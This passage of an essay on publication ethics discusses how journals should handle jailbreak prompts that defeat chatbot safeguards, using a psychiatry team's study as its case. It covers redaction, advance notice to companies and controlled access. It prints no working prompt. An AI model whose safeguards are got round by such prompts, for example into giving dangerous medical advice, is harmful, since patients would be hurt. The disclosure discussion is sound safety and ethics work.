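With redaction and controlled access, the psychiatry team could write one version for both venues. The team would start on 1 February by sending each company the prompt, the model version and the full conversations. The message would say that the article will not appear before 2 May, 90 days later, and would not ask for permission to publish.

The article would name both chatbots, give the test dates and success rates, and describe the class of method. It would include a template with the decisive wording removed. Reviewers would receive the exact prompt and the conversation records in confidence, and would be allowed to test the prompt. Readers could apply for the same material through a restricted-access repository. The data statement would name someone outside the team to handle requests and explain what applicants have to show. IBBIS plays a similar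 role for the Science protein study.

The team would rerun the prompt every six months and release it once it had failed on every model still in use. If the advice could kill someone, the team might prefer never to release the prompt. The press office would get only the redacted article, so it could not leak the prompt by accident.

Sharing the exact prompts only with researchers who apply for them should satisfy most of the rules, since IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and the GAMER checklist all allow authors to withhold the wording. Other researchers could still replicate the study, which is the purpose of ICMJE's request, so a sensible editor would probably agree. A journal that requires the full prompt in every case would have to make an exception. The main drawback is that somebody must read the applications, possibly for years.

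### Arguments over a common rule

COPE could make this easier by having its members ask authors at submission whether the paper or any accompanying file contains wording that defeats the safeguards of an AI system now in use. Authors who answered yes would state whom they had told and why readers need the exact words. The editor would then have to decide whether to print that wording and record the reason.

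Medical ethics offers some support for a duty of this kind. Thomas Ploug, as summarised by BioEdge, argues that medical editors are morally responsible for harm that results from what they publish. He proposes a code that would define the benefits and harms of publishing and list what an editor may do about them. Some of his other suggestions, such as special issues and press releases that highlight a sensitive topic, would suit the news that a chatbot is unsafe but would be a poor way to handle the jailbreak prompt itself.

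Critics of a new rule have good reason to worry about editors' judgement. An editor who cannot tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one may cut whatever looks alarming, and papers that embarrass AI companies will often look alarming. A company could even use the FORCE11 and COPE procedure to bury evidence by raising a concern about a published file. The journal could take the file down while it investigated, and readers might never learn why.

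A narrow rule would remove much of this danger. Editors could withhold the exact wording of the prompts but not the company's name, the failure rate or the authors' conclusions, and they would have to take outside advice before overruling an author. The public notice should also say that the prompts have moved to controlled access. The article has already disclosed the chatbot's flaw, so leaving out the reason for the change would mostly benefit the company. Leaving it out makes sense when a dataset reveals the location of a rare species, since poachers could look for old copies.

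The Partnership on AI warns that a business may present a restrictive release policy as responsible when it really wants to protect its intellectual property. If journals required notice, companies might try to negotiate each time they were notified. Journals can prevent this by requiring authors to inform the company and set a date, without requiring its consent. Controlled access is harder to defend on this point because an independent researcher would have less freedom than with an open appendix, even with a right of appeal.

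The objection that most jailbreak prompts add little harm is probably correct. Extra paperwork for all of them would waste time, and the Partnership warns that researchers may avoid an overly cumbersome review. That is a reason to keep the question short. If an author answers that the prompt is already public and failed on every current model last week, the editor could print it without asking more. The psychiatry team could not give that answer because its prompt works on two products that patients use.

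Journals that ask the same question can reach different answers. A literary journal may decide that readers need ten lines of a jailbreak to follow an interpretation, while a psychiatric journal may withhold every word of one that encourages self-harm. Authors who dislike the decision can post a preprint or try another journal, as happened with the horsepox paper. They have less reason to do so when an editor asks them to move one file than when the editor rejects the whole study.
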